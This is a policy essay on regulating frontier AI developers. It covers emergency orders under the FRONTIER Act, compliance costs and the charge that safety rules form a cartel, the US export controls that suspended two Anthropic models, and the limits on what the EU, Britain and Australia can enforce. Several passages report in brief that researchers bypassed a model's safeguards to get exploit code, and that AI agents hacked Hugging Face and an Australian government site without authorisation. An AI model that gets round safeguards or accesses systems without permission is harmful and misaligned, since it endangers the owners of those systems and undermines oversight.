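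The FRONTIER Act would give the American government a narrower power. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, first with a provisional order of up to 45 days and then with a final order of up to 90 days. Renewing a final order would require fresh findings. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could appeal to the courts. Breaking an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

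Less urgent problems would be harder to deal with. If a verifier found a developer's safeguards inadequate but no catastrophe imminent, it would recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether this was enough. The bill penalises a developer for failing to respond or for misrepresenting the facts, but as introduced it doesn't clearly penalise one that responds honestly and does too little. The Commerce Department could make some corrections mandatory by regulation. Trahan's November outline would fill this gap more directly by letting officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards. In its review of the June draft, the Institute for Law & AI had argued for somewhat stronger federal powers and thought Congress should not pass the draft as written.

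The American government can already act without such a law, as it did when it used export controls against Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act would make emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from improvised decisions and require the government to put its reasons in writing. But if the Secretary were unwilling to act, no other federal official could do so on those grounds.

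A power to stop releases also depends on evidence, so the law has to settle what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could release its model without a verifier's approval, and the government would have to prove the danger. Democratic Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act framework would instead require high-risk systems to undergo tests in isolated government facilities before release. If the tests were as limited as METR's are above 16 hours, the FRONTIER Act would usually allow the release, while Jayapal's framework could block it until somebody built a better test.

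## Do rules for frontier developers protect the companies they regulate?

Audits, verifiers and safety frameworks cost money, so a rich company may welcome a law that makes poorer rivals pay for them too. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* accuses Anthropic's chief executive of wanting this. It responds to an essay Amodei published in September 2026, which urged companies and governments to slow the pace at which AI models improve. The article argues that the regulation he favours would burden new companies so heavily that only established ones could cope. It also suggests that the real target is open models, which compete with Anthropic's closed ones. If the charge is right, safety rules narrow access to frontier AI.

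Rules could protect the companies they regulate in two ways, and either can work without the other. First, a fixed cost of compliance is a greater burden on a small company than on a large one, even if lawmakers did not intend to favour anybody. Second, in regulatory capture, the regulated companies influence the rules to serve themselves instead of the public. Captured rules can be strict, to keep rivals out, or lax, to spare the companies trouble.

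### What compliance costs

Suppose every developer had to buy a $5 million audit each year. A company that earns $100 million would spend 5% of its income on the audit, while a company that earns $65 billion would spend less than 0.01%. The smaller company's share would be 650 times as large. An auditor would charge the larger company more because it has more models and staff to examine, but almost certainly not 650 times as much.

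That $5 million is an illustration, because good estimates of the cost of complying with frontier laws are scarce. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats a common estimate that compliance with the EU's AI Act could take up 17% of an AI system's total cost. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives the same percentage alongside a sum of up to €400,000. The two figures agree only for a system that costs about €2.4 million, far less than a frontier model. The 17% also comes from a 2021 study, when the draft Act had no separate duties for general-purpose models. For both reasons, it cannot be used to estimate what a frontier developer pays.

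Most American estimates of compliance costs are for laws other than rules for frontier developers. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* reports that economists working on California's privacy rules estimated that a risk assessment would take 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, or about $6,800 per company in the first year. Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, asked four language models to estimate the cost of a bill on automated decisions and got $2 million to $6 million per company over a decade. That method is weak, and the bill covered a very wide range of ordinary business software.

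METR's investigation of the agents that attacked Hugging Face gives some indication of what developers have begun to spend. It used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), and OpenAI supplied them free. The figure excludes the investigators' time, and the work took six days instead of the planned two.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a far larger sum. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. Spread evenly, $1 billion is $200 million a year. That would be 0.3% of an income of $65 billion, but it is about what MiniMax or Z.ai spent on all its research compute in a year.

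No law requires Anthropic to use embedded evaluators, though a voluntary practice can become a legal expectation. The FRONTIER Act's text, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, requires a large developer to explain how its safety framework incorporates widely accepted industry practices. If the richest companies make embedded evaluators normal, an auditor may start to ask a much smaller developer why it has none, even if nobody intended that outcome.

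### Who the laws cover

The usual reply is that frontier laws exempt small companies. How well the exemptions work depends on where each law sets its threshold and whether the threshold is based on the model or the company. The EU's is based only on the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that the AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The American rules set a threshold ten times as high and usually add a financial test.

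| Rule | Training compute | Size of the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Over 10²⁵ operations | No test |
| California's SB 53, full duties | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers | Over 10²⁶ | No test |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developers | Over 10²⁶ | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
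| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developers | Over 10²⁶ | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 | Over 10²⁵ | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion spent on AI research and development |

Illinois also uses a revenue threshold. New York's legislature first chose a threshold of $100 million in compute spending, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), which predates the law's final form. The last row comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

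Reaching the compute thresholds costs less than their size suggests. With the formula and assumptions that gave $13 million for Kimi K2.5, a final run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $22 million and one of 10²⁶ about $225 million. Kimi K2.5 would have stayed below the European threshold of 10²⁵, but a start-up could cross it with its first big investment and owe the same safety tests as Google. The Act only presumes systemic risk above that threshold, so the start-up can argue that its model poses none, though making that case to the Commission also costs money.

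The American thresholds exclude most of the companies that the cartel charge concerns. At the top of Denain and Wu's range, MiniMax and Z.ai would each spend about $660 million on research compute in three years, less than the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold, although staff and other development costs would bring them closer. Scott Franklin, a Republican congressman, says the bill covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, as quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Obernolte's office. Similarly, Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED it was hard to imagine a start-up that met a $500 million revenue threshold.

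Companies just above a threshold have the most to fear. A company with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending over three years would barely qualify for the "large" tier. Three audits at $5 million each would equal 30% of its revenue but add only 1.5% to its spending, which investors mostly fund, so the audits wouldn't keep it out of the market. Embedded evaluators at $200 million a year would, because its whole budget is about $333 million a year. The bill also counts spending on security and evaluation towards the $1 billion, so a company that spends more on them reaches the heavier duties slightly sooner.

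A fixed compute threshold covers more companies as chips get cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites Epoch AI's count of 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by the spring of 2025, and projects that about as many will exceed the American threshold by the start of 2027. The FRONTIER Act requires a review of its thresholds at least every two years. It lets the Commerce Department raise them but not lower them, which would matter if a model below them turned out to be dangerous.

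### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that lawmakers should choose whom to regulate based mainly on the characteristics of companies. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion in a calendar year on research and development of general-purpose AI. Dean Ball later joined the White House's science office.

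Much of their case is that training compute is a poor sign of danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by using more computing time on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding, yet its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. GPT-5, a later example, took about 6 × 10²⁵ operations if Epoch's speculative estimate is right, so under the FRONTIER Act OpenAI wouldn't have had to file a report on what was briefly the best model in the world.

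Compute is also hard to count. A lawmaker must decide whether to include the operations that generated synthetic training data, and whether a run that crashes and restarts counts twice. States may decide differently, and a developer can arrange its training to stay just below the threshold. Spending is easier to check because companies already keep accounts. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the list of top companies to change more slowly than the list of top models.

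They add that some risks don't come from any single model. A developer may fail to guard a secret training method, or hire somebody who sabotages its safety systems. It may also combine a model that is good at working autonomously with another that has knowledge of pathogens. Rules that cover each model separately would miss these risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* likewise recommends that auditors examine a company's security, internal use of AI and safety decisions as well as its released products. The July attack on Hugging Face supports this view, since it depended on OpenAI's test setup as well as on the model.

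A high spending threshold appeals on competition grounds because it exempts start-ups. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that this reduces the pressure towards concentration and saves regulators' time for the companies that matter most. But a small company can now get close to the frontier by copying, and one that distilled a dangerous model for a few million dollars would fall far below a $1 billion threshold. New York's original bill tried to address this by also covering smaller models derived from large ones.

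Ball and Ramakrishnan don't want to abolish model-based rules, and they discuss combining them with company-based ones. The FRONTIER Act's heavier duties apply only to companies that cross both a compute threshold and a financial threshold. Requiring both gives small companies the most room, but it leaves more gaps than either threshold would alone. A rule that also applied to any company spending over $1 billion, whatever its compute, would have covered OpenAI's smaller models without affecting start-ups.

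### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The best evidence that regulation can concentrate a digital market comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Websites use outside vendors to place advertisements, count visitors and do similar jobs. Many vendors handle personal data, so the law made it riskier for websites to work with them.

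Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. Within a week, the websites were using 15% fewer vendors for European visitors. They dropped small vendors more readily than large ones, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share.

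The usual measure of market concentration is the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares. Four companies with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market give 3,000. If the largest takes seven percentage points from the smallest, the total rises about 17%, to 3,518, and the smallest loses most of its business.

The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising vendors, the group regulators watched most closely.

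Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect to six months after. Vendors of every size lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share in advertising and analytics. Websites that the law didn't cover also cut their use of vendors, which makes the effect harder to measure because researchers can't use them as an unaffected comparison group.

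Only part of the evidence from the GDPR applies to frontier AI. The GDPR covers companies of every size, so small vendors had no exemption like those in the American frontier laws. The market also had many small vendors, whereas frontier AI already has only a few large sellers, and any harm would fall mainly on the companies behind the leaders.

But the studies measured customers' choices, and an exemption doesn't control what customers do. A hospital might have to choose between a large developer's model with an auditor's report and a start-up's cheaper model without one. The hospital's lawyers may prefer the first, even though no law required the start-up to have an audit. The start-up could volunteer for an audit to compete, but then it would pay the fixed cost anyway. Whether AI buyers behave this way is still uncertain. A cheap standard audit for small developers, or a public subsidy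 for it, would reduce the risk.

### The cartel accusation

Few companies would gain more than Meta from a barrier based on size, yet Mark Zuckerberg opposes both a national regulator and a joint slowdown. Tech Times UK's *Zuckerberg Privately Warned Trump on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that he argued a delay of "even a month" could endanger the American lead over China. Three days after Amodei's essay, Zuckerberg wrote that every developer already has reason to move at a safe pace because customers will avoid untrustworthy models and courts can hold companies liable. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model to improve its security, without asking anyone else to wait (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*).

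Liability works more slowly than Zuckerberg implies. *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026) noted that his post came weeks after Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by American states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. A large payment may change a company's later behaviour, but it comes long after the products are released.

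Zuckerberg's opposition counts against the simplest version of the charge, that big companies want regulation because they are big. A company's position in the race might explain more, since a slowdown would suit the leaders and Meta is behind. But Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call within hours, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, even though Musk's SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five leading developers. The American Conservative suggests that the motive is financial losses, because developers spend enormous sums to keep up with one another and could all spend less if they agreed to slow down. It notes that OpenAI's losses were still growing in the second quarter of 2026, despite record revenue.

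This is a real motive, but it does not prove the accusation. If only the leaders slowed down, open-weight developers, who are about four months behind, would soon catch up, so a slowdown protects the leaders only if it also binds their followers. Amodei wants regulation of all American frontier companies, including unwilling ones, and coordination with China. Whether his plan would work as a cartel therefore depends on its details, particularly whether it limits companies that are still catching up. Amodei also asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that rivals could discuss safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of America's two competition authorities, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for regulation.

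One of the magazine's historical comparisons shows why an exemption for small companies doesn't prove that a rule is harmless to competition. In the 1930s Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed trade associations that would keep prices high, and he limited his plan to companies with at least 50 employees. The magazine's other comparison is with railways that published their rates so that no member of a cartel could secretly undercut the rest. It fits less well, because companies can't learn their rivals' prices from published safety tests.

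The accusation also covers the evaluators. METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but the ties are close enough to make a buyer or a rival doubt its neutrality. Accenture's position is more awkward because Anthropic will pay it directly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic wants the money to come from pooled or government sources in the long run. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers signed a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

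### How Anthropic's own bill would work

Companies' influence on the text of laws is easier to document than their motives. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, saying it created "a level playing field" by making disclosure compulsory. That suited both the public and Anthropic, which was already disclosing. Anthropic also asked for more detailed reporting of tests and warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations might miss powerful models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared frontier rules up to June 2026 and found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. A law that copies what the leading companies already do requires almost no extra work from them, but a company that newly crosses the threshold has to build a whole compliance system.

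The clearest case is a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October 2026. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish findings and hire independent evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the draft followed the framework Anthropic had released earlier in the year.

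Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared it with the FRONTIER Act and found it weaker in ways that matter to the companies:

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department | Evaluators who register and certify themselves |
| How to stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce issues an order and then defends it | Commerce has to persuade a federal judge first |
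| Changing the standards | Commerce writes them and can update them | Commerce can never set them |

In deciding whether to stop a model, the judge would not have to defer to the government or the evaluators, but would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model available. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but it would also keep state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. In June, Anthropic had written that without a strong federal law, states should keep "full authority to legislate".

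The draft has received some qualified praise. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done. He also thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act and expected self-certified evaluators to compete by offering the easiest audits. Hashim credits it with better provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. The government had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and used export controls against it in June, so the company might have wanted a judge involved to protect it from arbitrary orders, whatever it thought of its competitors.

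None of the reported provisions would put a new burden on start-ups. If the draft is an attempt at capture, it is lenient toward the leading companies but doesn't shut others out. That is a different fault from the one The American Conservative alleges, and exempting small companies would not fix it, but licensing evaluators would.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic told lawmakers within days that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Publicity worked here because somebody had leaked the text, but private negotiations are harder to judge. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* relays a report by Punchbowl, a Washington news outlet, that disagreements with Anthropic had put the three senators' agreement on hold. The report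 relies on unnamed sources and leaves open whether the company found the bill too strict or too weak.

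## How far can one country's law reach?

At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, about twice the population of the United States. Most of them therefore live under governments with no direct legal power over OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The argument's fourth premise is that one country's law stops at its borders, but borders limit some governments much more than others. The United States and China are home states, where the leading developers are based. The European Union has no leading developer, but it has a market where developers want to sell. Countries such as Australia have neither.

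### How Washington switched off two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the public with filters that block many cybersecurity requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend software. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. According to Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the company would need a licence before it could give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it didn't comply.

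Export controls usually stop goods or technology from leaving a country. American rules also cover "deemed exports", in which a foreign national gets access to controlled technology inside the United States. The order on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 therefore applied to a French engineer in San Francisco as well as to a bank in Paris, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

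The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this routine defensive work. The company gave the same exploit task to other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could do it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government gave no public reasons that would let outsiders check it.

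The order made no exception for allies. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) lists Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy among the countries it covered. Companies and public authorities in Europe had already been using the models, according to a Danish broadcaster cited in Dagens' *Europe’s AI dream hits a US roadblock*. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said British hospitals had been piloting the technology. When the British government asked for an exemption, the White House said there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The same article is inconsistent about whether the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access to Mythos or was still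 negotiating for it.

The order probably did little practical damage because the models had been out for only three days and older ones, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. A similar order against a model that hospitals had used for a year would do much more harm.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls four days later, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. When Anthropic announced this, it was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its partners abroad. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless programming requests. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on releases of later models and to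 report malicious activity. Anthropic also offered government evaluators early access to its most capable models, and computing power for their tests.

A law in an AI developer's home country can change a model for users everywhere. For example, a filter added to comply with a US law can also apply to users in Lagos, who had no say in it.

### Less accountable than a statute?

Anthropic obeyed the order but argued that it was the wrong way to block a model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company supported giving the government the power to block models under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It complained that the letter hadn't specified the danger and that officials had described the evidence only verbally.

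Anthropic had an interest in getting its product back, but Bloomberg's reporters, who saw the letter, also found no explanation in it of why the restrictions were necessary. The order had no end date. The 2018 US export-control statute exempts most decisions of this kind from the usual law for challenging federal agencies in court, so a company has narrower grounds for a challenge, such as a constitutional claim.

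The main argument for using export controls is that they were available. Congress hadn't passed a law on dangerous models, so an official who thought Fable 5 could help hackers would otherwise have had to wait for one. Speed alone doesn't justify bypassing a statute, though, since the FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce act first and defend the decision afterwards. The bigger difference is that the bill would require the Secretary to show an imminent catastrophic risk, and a technique that exposed a few software flaws probably wouldn't have qualified. Whether that is a weakness of the bill or a protection against overreaction depends on whether Anthropic was right about the other models.

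A request can be even less accountable than an order. Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). OpenAI agreed but said that this shouldn't become the long-term default. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on X that he had nothing against extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". There was no order for OpenAI to appeal and no decision for excluded customers to read.

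A better American statute would fix only part of this. It could give Anthropic a hearing, a deadline and review by a judge, but a British hospital would still have no right to be heard unless Congress granted it one. As described so far, neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's own draft would do that.

### Where a home state's power runs out

The June order worked because Anthropic kept the weights on servers it controlled and had to obey American law. Neither is true of Moonshot, which publishes its weights from China. The American government can't order Moonshot to withdraw a model, so it tries to limit the chips Moonshot can use to train the next one.

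American chip rules reach well beyond American territory. TSMC makes most leading chips in Taiwan, but under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over some foreign-made products that depend on American technology. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, sellers in May 2025 needed licences to ship advanced chips to China, to most of the Middle East and to companies anywhere with a headquarters or parent company in China. The Biden administration had written a much broader rule that January, which required licences worldwide, set limits per country and controlled the weights of advanced models. The Trump administration announced that it would rescind that rule and stopped enforcing it.

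The remaining rules left a gap, because they mainly controlled where chips went. Suppose a Malaysian company legally buys 10,000 Nvidia chips, puts them in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur and rents them to a Chinese developer over the internet. The chips never enter China, yet the developer can train a model on them. In May 2025 the Commerce Department treated renting out chips to train models for Chinese companies as a "red flag" for possible military use. Lau and colleagues report that the department issued an interim rule to address the gap on 16 November 2026.

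A rental rule depends on the provider knowing who its customers are. The Chinese developer in the example could rent through a company registered in Singapore, and an American official would have to find out who was behind it, which can take a long time. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, on suspicion of smuggling chips. The case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, but the Commerce Department didn't put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology, until 23 November 2026.

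The American government has also chosen not to use all its power. Lau and colleagues cite licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. If each chip were as fast as an H100, they would equal roughly three-quarters of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of the H200, the main Nvidia chip involved. A revised bill in Congress, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of top-end chips to Chinese buyers and stop them from renting such chips abroad.

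China, as a home state, can also restrict access to its developers' models. The Economist argued in July 2026 that both governments will restrict access to their models for economic and strategic reasons as well as for safety, and pointed to China's use of its rare-earth exports as leverage. Beijing could tell Chinese developers to stop publishing their weights, but it couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded. Existing open-weight models are therefore the part of frontier AI that is hardest for a home state to take away, and neither government can easily deal with a dangerous one.

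Theft could weaken a home state's control too. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told *The Guardian* that AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Licence requirements don't prevent theft, so protecting the servers matters at least as much as restricting who can be a customer.

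### What Europe can demand, and what it can't

The EU can regulate foreign AI developers through its market. The AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, and those based elsewhere have to appoint a representative there. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models. The maximum fine is 3% of yearly revenue. For a company with $65 billion in revenue, that would be about $2 billion, more than Anthropic's copyright settlement.

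Even the prospect of these powers seems to have influenced developers in other countries, as most of the best-known developers that published training-data summaries during 2026 are American. The Commission's first formal step, its August requests for information, was mild and concerned paperwork. The Commission would find it harder to change how a company in California trains a model or uses it internally, because the company could still do both if the model were withdrawn from sale in Europe.

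The June suspension showed another limit of European law, which can bar a model from the European market but can't keep one available there. When Fable 5 became unavailable, Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman for technological sovereignty, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. The EU had no legal means of enforcing this. Its officials negotiated with the White House, because Anthropic couldn't restore the service without American permission.

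Companies sometimes apply a European rule everywhere, which extends the rule's reach without any agreement between governments. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the "Brussels effect". In 2018, for example, Microsoft offered the main rights in Europe's privacy law to its consumer customers around the world. The effect is strongest when offering one version of a product is cheaper than offering two.

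Some duties for frontier developers fit that description well. Once OpenAI has posted a training-data summary online, an author in Brazil can read it as easily as one in Belgium. A developer that tests a model for European regulators doesn't need to repeat the test for Canada, because the weights are the same. If the test leads the developer to change the weights, every user gets the changed model. Filters are easier to vary by country because they run separately from the model. Companies can also more easily follow different rules in each country about whose conversations they may train on.

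A company can also leave Europe out. Meta's licence for its multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, gives no rights to people living in the EU or to companies based there. Meta had earlier blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation for a similar decision. European developers lost legal access to models that developers elsewhere could download, and no other country became safer, because Meta hadn't changed the models. Supporters of Europe's privacy rules could reply that the rules protect Europeans' data, which is a separate benefit.

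How a company responds to an EU rule depends on what compliance costs compared with its European revenue, and on whether it can separate European users from everyone else. A required document costs little to publish and is hard to confine to one region. A duty to delay every new model for six months would cost far more, and a developer might release its models elsewhere first. The EU can therefore probably export disclosure and testing requirements more easily than a strict limit on releases.

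### Britain's institute and the limits of goodwill

Britain has more influence than most countries without a leading domestically owned developer. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although it is American-owned. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-funded government body of its kind, and for several years developers gave it their models to test before release. All of this depended on the companies' permission and, as became clear in September 2026, on the US government's as well.

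Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American officials had reviewed them. In Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a British official confirmed the request.

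On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed its decision after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and that AISI could again test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Butcher, who relayed the story, also blamed the White House's order for Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1. That is uncertain, because Anthropic had withheld the model weeks before the request became public and hadn't explained why.

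The dispute lasted about six weeks, during which OpenAI and Anthropic released several models. A British law requiring tests before a model goes on sale in Britain would give AISI a firmer basis for testing than developers' goodwill. But an American export order would override that law in practice, because a developer couldn't hand over the model without breaking American law. The developer's only lawful choice might be to stay out of the British market.

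### What a country like Australia can do

In late September 2026 Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. Bloomberg called it one of the first known cases in which an AI agent hacked a public agency on its own. The Australian government could check its servers to see which files the agent had opened, but OpenAI owned the records that would show why the agent opened them and what happened to the information afterwards.

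Australia's parliament can summon witnesses and documents, but that power is hard to enforce against an engineer in San Francisco. Criminal law doesn't help much either, because hacking offences usually require a person who meant to get in or knew of the risk. Under American incident-reporting rules, reports go to American officials. Unless a contract or local law requires more disclosure, a foreign government learns only what the developer and the home state decide to share.

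Such a country has several ways to put pressure on a developer:

| Option | Pressure on the developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block the service | It loses the country's customers | Residents lose the service, and a block does nothing about agents that attack from abroad |
| Fine the company | It has to pay if it has local assets or wants to stay | Hard to collect from a company with neither |
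| Set conditions for government contracts | It must meet them to win the business | No effect on a developer that doesn't want the contract |
| Request information | Bad publicity if it refuses | The staff and records are abroad |
| Regulate local operators, such as hospitals | None directly | The model itself doesn't change |

Blocking a service can work when the regulator's demands are modest. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding clearer privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to their data being used in training. These changes cost OpenAI little, and Italy could have drawn other European regulators into the dispute, which Australia can't do.

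Suppose a country accounts for 1% of a developer's $65 billion revenue, or $650 million a year. The developer would probably spend $20 million a year on local staff and incident reports to keep that business. But it wouldn't delay a new model's worldwide release by several months, because it could lose more than $650 million to competitors. A small country can therefore win local concessions by threatening to block a service, but it is unlikely to change what a developer builds.

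Conditions in government contracts look the most useful, because a government can sue a company that breaks them. The Australian government could require any AI company that sells to it to report within 24 hours when one of its agents enters a public system without permission, to keep the agent's records for a year, and to send a senior employee to answer parliament's questions. These conditions could cover every agent the company runs, including those in tests unrelated to the contract. They would have helped in this case only if OpenAI had wanted Australian government business enough to sign.

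Governments also have full power over the organisations under attack. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make providers of essential services such as health, energy and water report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Butcher reports that Narayan planned amendments on AI-related breaches. Such rules are an ordinary use of national law, and they reduce the harm from a dangerous model whoever built it. But hospitals and water companies bear the cost, not the developer that could have prevented the attack.

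None of these options secures access to a model that a home state has decided to withhold. The Economist suggests that countries build data centres, prepare to switch to open-weight models, and become big enough customers that American developers lobby against restrictions on their behalf. It also raises the possibility of deals in which a developer promises a country the same models as America in return for data centres. The Decoder reports that Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't build competitors to Mythos and should secure access through contracts, backed by credible threats over trade.

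The June order is a problem for the contracts, because Anthropic's promises to its customers didn't bind the Commerce Department. Röttger's trade threats address this problem better, because they put pressure on the government that controls the licence. Few countries can make such threats credibly. The Netherlands could, because chip factories need machines made by the Dutch company ASML, and so could Taiwan and South Korea. Using such a threat might also harm the country that makes it. Taiwan, for example, depends on the United States for its defence.

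Others prefer to rely less on foreign models. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wants Europe to develop and run its own, and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen thinks Europe needs several providers because companies may stop publishing open weights. Whether public money could achieve this is a separate question from what the law can do.

### What governments can do together

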